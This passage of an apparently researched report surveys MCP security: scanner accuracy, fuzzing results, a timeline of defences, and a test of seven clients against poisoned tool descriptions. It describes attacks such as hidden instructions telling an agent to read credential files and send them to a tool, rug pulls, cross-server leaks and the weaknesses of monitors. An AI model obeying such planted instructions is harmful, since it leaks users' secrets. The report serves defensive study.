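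The official records support this view. They list the Gemini CLI flaw under existing categories that include command injection, and the Hugging Face flaw under the category for overly permissive allowlists. Check Point researchers Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal reached a similar conclusion about frameworks for building agents. According to *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a blog post about their talk, they disclosed eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks and blamed the frameworks' code, treating prompt injection only as the means of reaching the flaws.

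The security company Hadrian reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against treating prompt injection as another version of SQL injection. In SQL injection, text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately. They can't do the same with a language model, because it takes in instructions and data together as text.

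These positions are compatible because the warning is about how an attacker gets in, while the old categories describe what the attacker can do afterwards. Most of the flaws that Meged and Mohiuddin found are known access-control errors, and the vendors repaired them with familiar fixes such as checking addresses, enforcing lists and separating jobs. Because nobody can yet stop attackers from getting in, those repairs matter more than they would in ordinary software.

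Agents do make such errors harder to find. A conventional program mostly follows paths that its developers wrote, so a reviewer can examine them. An attacker can ask an agent, in plain language, to try any sequence of approved actions, including ones no developer imagined. For example, the agent might read a key and then download files in an order that reveals it. Meged advises teams to look beyond what an agent may do and trace where the results go, whether to a public page, a settings file or a tool with wider access.

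## What can today's security tools find in an MCP server?

Security tools can find many coding errors in an MCP server and some poisoned tool descriptions. They rarely detect the trust-model failures that arise when an agent combines several servers, because most examine one server at a time.

The security tools available for MCP mostly fall short of what a mature tool would offer. Users would know how often a mature tool misses a flaw and how often it flags a sound server. Ideally, someone other than its maker would measure both rates, on a test set also used for rival tools. The tool would also observe what a server does while it runs and follow data from one server to another.

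Security tools can look better in their makers' tests than in other people's. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that looks for dangerous paths through a server's code, then has an agent try to exploit them. In its makers' test, it flagged none of 130 servers without known flaws and missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 273 servers for *ToFu* (2026), and it reported 11 working exploits. Four of those were in tools whose purpose is to run the code or commands they receive. Ananto and colleagues were comparing VIPER-MCP with their own tool, so their test isn't neutral either. They also cite a July 2026 study by Pei Chen and others, which found that MCP scanners disagree widely.

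Shared test sets are starting to appear. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 servers, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) has 24 that its researchers validated, 14 of them critical. Both sets are small, and they can show which known flaws a tool misses but not how often it wrongly flags a secure server.

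### Six kinds of tool

| Type of tool | Coding errors | Semantic flaws | Trust-model failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static code analysis | Many, if they follow a known pattern | Rarely | A few that show in one server's code |
| Inspection of tool descriptions | Rarely | Obvious tool poisoning | Rarely |
| Pinning of approved definitions | No | Poisoned text added after approval | Rug pulls that change the definition |
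| Dynamic testing | Many, in tools that the tester can run | Only if the test includes a model | Rarely |
| Gateways | Can block some attempts to exploit them | Known attack text | Only those its rules anticipate |
| Tracking of untrusted data | Some | The harmful action that follows | Yes, if it covers every connected server |

### Reading the code

A static analyser examines source code without running it. The simplest kind searches for text patterns, such as a call to a function that starts another program. More thorough analysers, such as GitHub's CodeQL, trace a value's path through the code. In an MCP server, the trace can start at a tool argument, which the model fills in. If that value can reach a function that opens a file or runs a command, and nothing checks it on the way, the analyser raises an alert.

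Pattern matching is much better at detecting some flaws than others. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and checked 294 of the alerts by hand. Of the alerts about dependencies without a fixed version, 93 percent were correct. Of those about command injection, only 17 percent were correct, because that flaw depends on what the program later does with a piece of text. A single rater checked the alerts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large to come from one person's judgement.

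His scanner was also correct in 79 percent of its alerts about servers that pass a caller's credential on to another service, which is a form of confused deputy. Static analysis can therefore find a trust-model failure if the whole mistake is visible in one server's code.

A long list of alerts may have little to do with MCP. CodeQL raised 59 on a server for Google Workspace, but Ananto and colleagues found that its alerts on this and two similar servers were about matters such as logging sensitive values and switching off certificate checks. Few were about unsafe tool arguments. (Their own tool found nothing on the Google Workspace server, which proves little, because only one of the server's tools worked without a Google account.)

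Language models can also review code. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary software, tested agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 78 percent of the flaws they reported were real, and they found about half of the known flaws. Rule-based analysers did worse on both measures. Newer models may do better, but a review that misses about half of the known flaws cannot show that a server is safe.

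None of these reviewers knows what else a user will connect, so none of them would find the issue-tracker leak.

### Reading the tool descriptions

Some scanners inspect the text that the model will read. Cisco's mcp-scanner checks tool names and descriptions against YARA rules, which are text patterns written in a format that malware analysts use. It can also use a language model to judge each description, and it can check whether what a function does matches its documentation.

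Rules like these often flag a tool for what it can do rather than for signs of tampering. In the comparison by Ananto and colleagues, the rules flagged tools whose names referred to running PowerShell scripts and sending Gmail messages. AppSec Santa (2026), an independent website, ran Cisco's scanner and Invariant Labs' mcp-scan on 33 servers in April 2026. The scanners produced 27 alerts, six of which the site considered genuine.

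Cisco's rules did even worse in a larger test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) used 1,871 recorded agent sessions that involved tampering with MCP. The rules flagged 15.9 percent of the sessions where the attack worked and 16.3 percent of those where it didn't, which is about as good as guessing. The comparison may be a little unfair, because a scanner that reads only the description can't predict whether a particular agent will obey it, and some of the "false" alarms may have been about text that was malicious.

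The paper's own detectors did better. One that used the language model Qwen caught 73.2 percent of the successful attacks, with false alarms in 7.3 percent of the other sessions. But when the researchers limited false alarms to 5 percent, its detection rate fell below 1 percent. Qwen gave many sessions the same confidence score, so a slightly stricter cut-off removed most of the correct alerts along with the false alarms.

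Scanners for agent skills face much the same problem. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compared several on one test set. A Cisco scanner detected 2.5 percent of malicious skills and flagged 1.1 percent of harmless ones. SkillFortify detected 25.3 percent but also flagged half of the harmless skills. A simple classifier that counts words detected 95.6 percent and flagged 62.4 percent of the harmless skills. No method combined a high detection rate with few false alarms on skills from sources it had not seen.

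Using a model to inspect a server creates a further risk, because the model has to read the attacker's text. Yang and colleagues therefore designed Tencent's scanner to treat the files it examines as untrusted, so that an attacker can't get a server approved just by putting instructions in its files.

A server can also have honest tool descriptions but dangerous permissions. While setting up their tests for *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed that a server for Apple Notes required access to the entire disk, and that another, for the Godot game engine, came with automatic approval for sensitive operations. Both are clear examples of placing too much trust in a tool. mcp-scan flagged neither because it checked tool descriptions but not source code or settings.

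### Checking for changes after approval

Pinning is a defence against rug pulls. When a user approves a server, the client stores a fingerprint of details such as the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas. It later checks the current version against that fingerprint, and warns the user or blocks the tool if they don't match. Pinning works without judging whether the text is malicious, so it avoids most of the problems that description scanners have.

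Somebody still has to judge the changes, and there are many. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 40.6 percent had changed "silently", meaning that the server's description or the address it pointed to changed while its identifiers stayed the same. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

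Most of these changes are probably harmless. About 36 percent of the servers had rewritten their description, which may only mean a corrected typo. Another 4.2 percent, or 370 servers, kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects most of those moves to be routine migrations, but a hijacked server would look the same, and the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed it. He recommends that clients pin the host and the package's fingerprint and ask for consent again if either changes. That seems sensible, because warning about host changes at 370 servers over eleven months would produce far fewer alerts than warning about every edited description.

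The registry does not store tool definitions, so Kraishan could not measure how often the tools themselves changed. A client has to keep its own record of the definitions.

Pinning doesn't help if the first version of a tool's definition was already poisoned, because the client will keep accepting that version. It also misses changes that a remote server's operator makes to what a tool does without changing its definition, because the fingerprint still matches.

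### Running the server

A dynamic tester runs the server, sends it inputs and checks what it does. Ananto and colleagues based their tester, ToFu, on fuzzing, which feeds a program many slightly altered inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, so they can miss a tool that reads a file it should never open and then returns a normal answer.

ToFu tests whether a tool behaves as its documentation says it should. For example, if the documentation describes an argument as a path to "a file within the workspace", the tool should refuse paths that lead elsewhere. A language model reads the description and selects suitable checks from a fixed set of 74. ToFu then fuzzes each tool for a minute with inputs that have the right format but break the documented rules. The checks determine whether something has gone wrong, without involving the model. For Python servers, ToFu can monitor which files the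 server opens and which addresses it contacts. For other servers, it mostly checks whether the tool accepted an input it should have refused.

The researchers started with 13,875 records from an existing collection of MCP projects. They kept Python and JavaScript servers with at least ten stars on GitHub, removed duplicates and found 1,404 that offered tools. Many of these would not start or needed a password for an outside service. The final 273 servers each had at least one working tool, and together they contained 3,405 tools, not all of which worked.

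ToFu produced 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reproduced them and read the code to learn what each server was for. They rejected 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 verified bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 servers.

Of the tested servers, 43 percent had at least one verified bug, but most of the bugs were fairly mild. Two types account for 68 percent of the total. In 115 cases, a tool returned an attacker's text without making it safe to display, which matters mainly if a web page later shows it. In another 58, an attacker could write misleading entries in a log. The more serious bugs include 64 that let a tool reach files outside its permitted folder, seven SSRF flaws and three that let an attacker run operating-system commands.

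The 43 percent figure also doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. The 273 servers are about a fifth of those that offered tools, and the selection left out most servers that need a login. Those servers may have more careful developers, but they also tend to protect more valuable data.

Ananto and colleagues call their findings "semantic security bugs" because the code doesn't behave as its documentation says. They are still coding errors, which each server's developer can fix by checking the input. ToFu tests one tool at a time, and the researchers leave sequences of calls and systems with several agents to future work.

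The same fuzzer doesn't always find the same bugs, so users should run it more than once. Three identical runs each reported between 427 and 436 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. Extra time helped a little, since 22 of the 253 verified bugs appeared only in longer tests of up to a day per server. Users should also run the fuzzer inside a sandbox, because during the experiments one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions that it didn't own, and a third started processes without limit.

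Some problems are easier to find by reading the code. About a fifth of the servers that only static tools flagged had issues that fuzzing doesn't reveal, such as lax rules about which websites may contact them. But static tools can't confirm that an attack works. Five methods other than ToFu, including CodeQL, Cisco's scanner and a review by Claude Sonnet 5, together flagged 198 of the 273 servers. They flagged all but eight of the 118 servers that ToFu did, though often for different reasons.

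Testers can also examine servers that are live on the internet. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined 414 of the about 640 servers it had confirmed. In one of its counts, 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days later, so a test result may describe a server that no longer exists.

### How common are flaws in MCP servers?

The study by Hasan and colleagues is often cited for finding general vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5 percent. Neither percentage is a share of the 1,899-server total that the paper's summary gives beside them.

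The researchers collected the 1,899 servers in March 2025 from Anthropic's official list and a search of GitHub. They removed projects with fewer than ten stars, which left 583. SonarQube, a general-purpose code analyser, reported 277 vulnerabilities across 42 of the 583 servers (7.2 percent). Half of the affected servers had exposed credentials such as passwords or access keys.

To check for tool poisoning, mcp-scan was run on a random sample of 83 of the 583 servers, because it needs each server installed and configured. Ten scans failed even after the scanner's maintainers had fixed a bug, so the 5.5 percent is four servers out of 73. Even if all four alerts were right, a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent. The paper calls the alerts "potential" tool poisoning.

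Other studies suggest that many such alerts are wrong. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions in four registries. The researchers read the descriptions and found that most of the servers were demonstrations of the attack, and five only mentioned other tools in a way that might confuse a model. Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in any of its 14,353 servers.

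The scanner found no poisoning, but it looked only for the obvious kind and would miss disguised instructions. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories. Kraishan puts the upper limit for obvious poisoning at 0.027 percent of servers, but counting only those repositories raises it to about 0.09 percent. Both figures are far below 5.5 percent, so obvious poisoning seems rare in public registries. Nobody has a good estimate for the subtle kind.

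| Study | Servers tested | Method | Result | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 | SonarQube | 7.2% with a general vulnerability | Checked how a sample was categorised |
| Hasan and colleagues | 73 | mcp-scan | 5.5% with potential tool poisoning | None reported for these alerts |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | Text patterns | 7.6% with a serious flaw, after correction | 294 alerts and 120 files without alerts |
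| Ananto and colleagues | 273 | Fuzzing | 43% with a verified bug | All 508 candidates |

The results in the table differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Kraishan's first result was 11.1 percent, which he reduced to 7.6 percent to allow for false alarms. Most of these servers accept connections without a login or from any website. ToFu's total is mostly tools that don't check their inputs. Users can learn very little from a figure like "7 percent" or "43 percent" unless they know which flaws it covers.

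Popularity is not much help in choosing a server. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of alerts. After he adjusted for size and age, popular servers had somewhat fewer alerts, but they also tended to have more code, and servers with more code had more alerts.

### When most alerts are false

A scanner can have good error rates and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alert. Suppose that 5 percent of 1,000 servers are poisoned, and that a scanner detects 90 percent of poisoned servers and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. (These rates are invented, and much better than most of those above.)

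Of 1,000 servers, 50 are poisoned, and the scanner flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 clean servers. A reviewer therefore gets 140 alerts, of which 32 percent are correct, and five poisoned servers go undetected. For half of the alerts to be correct, the scanner would have to flag fewer than 5 percent of the clean servers.

Poisoning may well be rarer than that. If only five of the 1,000 servers are poisoned, the same scanner finds four or five of them and flags about 100 clean ones, so roughly 96 percent of its alerts are false. For half of its alerts to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45 percent.

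This is why the share of alerts that are false differs so much from the share of clean servers that a scanner flags. AppSec Santa reports a "false positive rate" of about 78 percent, meaning that 21 of its 27 alerts were wrong, not that the scanners flagged 78 percent of the clean servers. In the invented example, 68 percent of the alerts are false although the scanner flags only 10 percent of clean servers.

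At the rates measured for Cisco's rules, scanning the 1,000 servers would produce about 8 correct alerts and 155 false ones. About 5 percent of the alerts would be correct, the same share a reviewer would get by picking servers at random. Those rates come from agent sessions, though, and might differ for servers.

A second scanner can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same invented error rates and checks only the 140 flagged servers. It would flag about 40 of the 45 poisoned servers and fewer than 10 of the 95 clean ones, so about four in five of the remaining alerts would be right. But two scanners that match similar words in the same descriptions will tend to flag the same harmless tools. Combining a description scanner with a test that runs the server would probably be more useful.

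### Testing the agent instead of the server

Attack benchmarks such as MCPTox and MCP Security Bench measure how agents respond to malicious tools. Such a benchmark gives the agent an ordinary task, places an attacker's instructions where the agent will read them, and counts how often the agent follows them. Ananto and colleagues also mention MCPSecBench, which turns a catalogue of known MCP threats into tests, and MCPXKIT, which combines 31 attack methods.

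These benchmarks are better than server scans for studying semantic flaws, but each success rate applies only to one model in one harness. Scores for models from 2025 are dated because developers have replaced those models and often the software around them. Users also can't learn anything about the servers they have installed from a good score.

A 2026 experiment by Ananto and colleagues found a weakness that a test of the model alone could miss. They asked a model to repeat a piece of text word for word. The text was formatted as a tool call, so the software around the model executed it, with arguments the attacker had chosen. This worked in all six agent frameworks they report, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. Repeating text seems harmless, so a benchmark that rewards models for refusing dangerous requests might not count this as a failure. The experiment is also the best argument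 for ToFu's approach of treating every argument as untrusted.

### Following data between servers

A gateway sits between an agent and its servers and can block a call before it takes effect. *AgentBound* (2025) distinguishes such monitors from scanners because monitors can intervene when an agent breaks a policy. A gateway might reject a path outside a permitted folder even if a bug in the server would let it through. It can also filter results for known attack phrases, but it has the same difficulty as description scanners in telling an attack from ordinary text.

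Trust-model failures are harder to block. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) points out that any installed server can affect any other through the agent. A gateway that checks calls one at a time would approve every step of the issue-tracker leak. To stop the leak, it would have to check the comment against a record of the agent's earlier calls, which read the issue and the private file.

Tracking untrusted data goes further by labeling information when it enters the system. The harness would mark the issue as text from a stranger and the file as private. It would then block any attempt to post data from the private file, even if the model had been manipulated into making it.

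The information is hard to track because the model can summarise it, translate it or write it in another form. A tracker that looks only for exact copies would miss a leak if the model had rephrased the file. Treating everything the model writes after reading the file as private would catch the leak, but it would also stop the developer's agent from posting a legitimate reply after reading the source code to diagnose a crash. A practical system has to use a rule between these extremes or ask the user about doubtful cases.

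Testing tools have begun to test for such interactions. Ananto and colleagues describe Chord, which runs real tools and checks specifically for attacks that pass from one tool to another. These attacks are closer to the issue-tracker leak than anything a scanner can find in a single server. A tester still can't try every combination that users might assemble, since even 100 servers can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

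## How far did defences trail the spread of MCP?

Within five months of MCP's release, security researchers had described a way to attack MCP clients and published a tool to detect it. Protection that requires no effort from the user has taken much longer. In November 2025, a year after the release, most of the clients in one comparison still passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

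The lag depends on which defence you count. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) puts the protocol's first anniversary on 25 November 2025, so the intervals below start on 25 November 2024.

### A chronology of attacks and defences

The earliest dated attack report here is Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which introduced the term "tool poisoning attack" on 1 April 2025. It also described rug pulls and showed that a malicious server could change how an agent used a trusted server's email tool. Ten days later, the security company's *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a free scanner for these attacks.

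| Date | Event | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The specification adds tool annotations, which are labels for a tool's risks | 4.0 |
| 1 April 2025 | Invariant Labs describes tool poisoning | 4.2 |
| 11 April 2025 | Invariant Labs releases MCP-Scan | 4.5 |
| 2025 | The flaw in mcp-remote receives the identifier CVE-2025-6514 | 13 at most |
| 25 November 2025 | A new specification comes with formal rules for governing the project | 12.0 |
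| December 2025 | Anthropic donates MCP to a Linux Foundation body | 12 to 13 |
| 2026 | The US National Security Agency publishes guidance on MCP | 13 or more |
| June 2026 | An internet draft proposes security rules for MCP | About 18 |
| 28 July 2026 | The fifth specification release adds mandatory authorisation checks | 20.0 |
| No date yet | Most clients block tool poisoning by default | Still open |

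Some of these events may not have been the first of their kind, so the true intervals could be shorter. Hou and colleagues' survey of MCP's security threats dates from March 2025, slightly before Invariant's report. Before the NSA issued its advice, Invariant's report had already recommended that clients show users the full tool descriptions, pin approved versions and restrict the flow of data between servers. The MCP project says its Security Interest Group now works on guidance with OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

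The specification's response is the hardest to put a date on. Tool annotations, which let a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, for instance, came out six days before Invariant's report, so they were not a reply to it. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that the default values are cautious and that a tool without labels counts as one that can make destructive changes. But a malicious server can label its tool read-only, so clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

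The July 2026 release came almost 16 months after Invariant's report. It responds to a known attack, but not to tool poisoning. None of the changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to look for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, and Model Context Protocol had announced no later specification by late November 2026. A proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in spring 2026, when Model Context Protocol listed the relationship between annotations and security as an open question.

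### How seven clients handled poisoned tools

Huang, Huang and two colleagues at the New York Institute of Technology compared seven MCP clients in November 2025. They posted their study, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, in March 2026. A journal version with the same results, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, followed in May.

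For each test, they connected a client to a malicious server on their own machine and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The server's tool descriptions contained hidden instructions for one of four attacks. The first told the model to read credential files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. The others told it to log the user's activity with every other tool, to show a link with a disguised destination, or to download a script and run it.

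The researchers called a result "safe" if something prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran into warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected. They also checked whether each client examined tool descriptions before accepting them, which they called static validation.

| Client | Reading secret files | Logging activity | Disguised link | Running a script | Static validation |
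|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe | No |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Partial |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe | No |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partial |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | No |
| LangFlow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial | No |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Four of the five unsafe results came from Cursor. No client was safe against all four attacks, although the paper's conclusion gives Claude Desktop an attack success rate of zero.

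A "safe" result often had little to do with the client's own protections. Claude Desktop and Continue had no static validation, and the researchers credit the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with refusing to read the secret files. A user who switches models in the same client may lose that protection. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers could not produce a clickable link.

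Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the same model gave different results in different clients. Their data don't support this very well. The three clients that ran only Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code) each had three safe results and one partial one. Cursor did worst, but it used several models under its default setting, so its poor results could come from the client, the models or both.

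The script test also may not measure tool poisoning, because the researchers explicitly told Cursor and Cline to run the script. In tool poisoning, the agent follows a hidden instruction while doing another task. Cursor and Cline both refused obviously suspicious addresses, but an attacker could easily choose a more ordinary one.

The researchers checked five other protections. Only Cline clearly showed users all of a tool's arguments, and only Cline kept a full log that users could inspect. Claude Desktop and Cline gave clear warnings about risky operations, Cursor gave none, and the other four were inconsistent. Four clients had no way of detecting injected instructions. The researchers could not confirm that any client ran tools in a sandbox, but they relied on documentation rather than testing.

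The study gives one verdict for each combination and no success rates, and the software versions it tested are now about a year old. It also didn't test whether clients detect changes to an approved tool, so it can't show how many users had protection against rug pulls.

### When a defence exists but users don't have it

The file-reading test closely copied an attack that Invariant Labs had demonstrated on Cursor in April 2025. In Invariant's version, a calculator tool included instructions for the model to send it private keys in an extra argument. Cursor's approval dialog didn't show the user the argument's full contents. Seven months later, the attack still worked on Cursor, and the user still saw only a request to add two numbers.

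By then anyone could have used Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, which also pinned tool descriptions, but it ran only when a user started it from the command line. The user had to know about the risk, install the scanner and agree to send tool names and descriptions to Invariant. A developer who worried about tool poisoning therefore had a defence 4.5 months after MCP's release, while someone who installed Cursor and accepted its default settings still had none after 12 months.

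The July 2026 specification shows the same difference on a smaller scale. Its new checks existed on the day of release, but Anthropic, which created MCP, had not finished delivering them. That day, the company told users in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that support for the specification would reach Claude products "soon".

A client can also have a safeguard that people are unlikely to use well. Huang and colleagues note that some approval dialogs contain every argument but make the user scroll sideways to read long ones. An attacker can hide stolen data in the part that is off screen. People who approve dozens of calls a day may stop reading even the part they can see.

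### Does the specification set security requirements?

In June 2026, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who described protocol pivoting, submitted an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, under the name Syed. In the draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Syed (2026) claims that the MCP specification "does not include normative security requirements". Normative requirements are binding, and standards usually mark them with words such as "must" and "must not".

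The claim was wrong when he made it. Three months earlier, Hungerford and colleagues had described the rule that clients must treat tool annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted. The project had also settled the contents of its next specification on 21 May. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) lists six proposals that strengthen authorisation, including one that requires a check against mix-up attacks.

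A mix-up attack exploits the way users sign in to remote servers. The user logs in through an authorisation server, which sends the client a short-lived code that the client exchanges for an access token. A client connected to many MCP servers may use many authorisation servers. In the attack, the client mistakenly sends one authorisation server's code to another, which the attacker controls. The new rule requires the client, before redeeming the code, to compare the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded earlier.

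The final specification also requires clients to store credentials separately for each authorisation server, not to use them with any other, and to register again if an MCP server moves to a new authorisation server.

The authorisation rules still leave gaps. Authorisation servers "should" name themselves in the response but don't have to, and if one omits its name, the client has nothing to compare. The project plans to require clients to reject such responses in a future version. The rules also apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP, the web's standard protocol, and not to local servers that use the STDIO transport.

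A narrower version of Syed's claim would be right. Huang and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't require clients to validate the descriptions servers send. An MCP client could follow every authorisation rule and still give a poisoned description to its model, because those rules cover who is connecting and what access they have, not whether the text is safe to follow.

The draft was also out of date because it would forbid servers to process tool calls before the "initialize" handshake is complete, and the release candidate had already removed that opening exchange. The advice remains useful for servers that run older versions of MCP. Syed's own requirements are not binding, because anyone can submit an internet draft and this one is informational. It expires on 3 December 2026 unless he renews it.

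### Why did protection take so long?

Rapid adoption partly explains why defences trailed. According to Huang and colleagues, one marketplace listed more than 18,000 MCP servers within about a year of the protocol's release. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monthly SDK downloads had passed 400 million, a fourfold increase that year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, but they clearly grew.

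Invariant needed only about four months to find attacks, but MCP's fast growth makes defences harder to deploy because each change to the protocol affects more software. The July release broke compatibility with older versions, and the project gave developers ten weeks to test it. The project has also promised to keep a feature for at least 12 months after marking it for removal. This is sensible for developers, but it could keep a risky feature in use for a year or more.

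The client comparison better supports a different explanation, that many safeguards were optional. Five of the seven clients had no static validation seven months after Invariant had published both the attack and a scanner, so their developers could have added a basic check without inventing anything. Some may have had good reasons not to, because such checks are unreliable. That reason doesn't apply to showing users the full arguments of a tool call, which Cline did.

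The project has made at least one recommended safeguard mandatory. Earlier specifications advised servers to ask the user for input only while handling a request from the client. The July 2026 version requires this, so a compliant server can no longer prompt a user without warning.

Unclear ownership probably contributed to the delay, particularly in the first year. The project adopted a formal governance structure and rules for its working groups only with the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Responsibility is now clearer but still divided, with separate groups for authorisation, annotations and the registry. A poisoned description could concern several of these groups, while the client's developer is responsible for the dialog that a user sees. The dispute with OX Security over local servers shows how easily each party can blame another.

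Prompt injection has no general fix, which explains more about the specification than about the clients. The project could write a strict rule against mix-up attacks because OAuth already had a remedy that any client can apply and anyone can test. No comparable test exists for hidden instructions, so no developer could be sure of complying with a rule that required clients to reject every malicious description.

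But several useful measures don't depend on solving that problem. A client can show a tool's full description, ask for approval again when it changes, and limit which files the tool can reach, without deciding what the text means. The specification could require some of these measures, and client developers could add them without waiting for it. The lack of a general fix is therefore a weak reason for the lack of basic precautions.

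### Is this how new protocols normally develop?

Defenders of MCP can reply that protocols often become more secure after people start using them. Email and the web both spread before encryption was common. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012 but had no standard check against mix-up attacks until 2022. MCP added that check after 20 months, which is quick by that measure.

MCP's original purpose also helps explain some of the early gaps. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, says the protocol was designed for one AI application talking to a server on the same machine. The user might well have written that server or chosen it carefully. Connecting to many strangers' servers over the internet required stronger rules, and the foundation presents the July 2026 release as hardening the protocol for production use.

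This reply works well for authorisation, where the project has replaced loose practices with firm requirements, but less well for tool poisoning. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, before MCP existed, and Invariant compared rug pulls to a known problem with software packages that change after users trust them. MCP's designers could have anticipated both risks, even if they couldn't have prevented every attack.

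The comparison with older protocols is also a poor guide to how much harm a delay can cause. An early flaw in a little-used protocol affects few people, but MCP gained thousands of servers within a year, and many agents that use it hold credentials for email, files or company databases.

Future rules may reach developers faster. Under a policy in the July 2026 release, a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the project's conformance suite has a matching test. The project also uses this suite to score the official SDKs. The scores will show whether an SDK follows a rule, but not whether an application built on it shows users what they are approving. Huang and colleagues propose a certification programme for clients, with minimum security requirements and public disclosure of each client's protections, which could also cover what applications show users.

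## What stops researchers from reporting these flaws?

A researcher who finds a trust-model failure in an AI agent may not know where to report it, and often has to write a separate report for each company involved. She may also lack legal permission to test some of the software. Any report she sends joins a queue that AI tools have made much longer.

AI researchers repeatedly asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues where to report flaws that affected several developers. Often the only option was to file several reports, each on a different form. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), the team compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and then built a shared reporting form.

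### Twelve systems, five problems

The 12 systems include two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google. The others belong to coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, AI incident databases, and bodies such as the OECD. The researchers looked at most of them in the second half of 2025, so some details are out of date. For instance, Anthropic has since closed the unpaid programme whose form they studied.

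The first obstacle is finding a reporting channel. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The rules also vary in ways that matter to anyone nervous about reporting. Only three of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

The second obstacle is unclear scope. Some reporting systems accept only vulnerabilities, others accept only incidents that have already happened, and they categorize flaws differently.

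Third, the forms range from seven fields to 53 and omit details that developers need. Developers told the researchers that they want to know the model's version and how the reporter reached it, such as through a website or another company's product, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. For an agent, the harness and the connected servers matter at least as much.

The fourth problem is that developers rarely share reports with competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of such sharing, even when the competitors' models probably have the same weakness. The last problem, which has little bearing on MCP, concerns child sexual abuse material. Possessing the evidence can be a crime, and most reporting forms offer no guidance.

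The consultation ran from June to August 2025. Fourteen of the experts were academics, nine worked for AI developers and three for bounty platforms. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. The organisations consulted did not include the small open-source projects that maintain many MCP servers, so it is unclear what kind of reports those maintainers could handle.

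### One form for many recipients

A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other fields she sees. Six are required, and a full report can have up to 30. She can add steps to reproduce the flaw and figures on how often it occurs.

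The website turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. She can download it without leaving a copy on the site, or choose recipients from a list that the site partly fills in based on the affected system.

That last step is the least finished. Longpre and colleagues report that several organisations have committed to connecting their systems. But on 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre described the site as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

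One connection leads to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there will review reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected suppliers. They can also issue CVEs and publish notes for the software's users. These commitments don't include fixing the flaws or paying researchers for reporting them.

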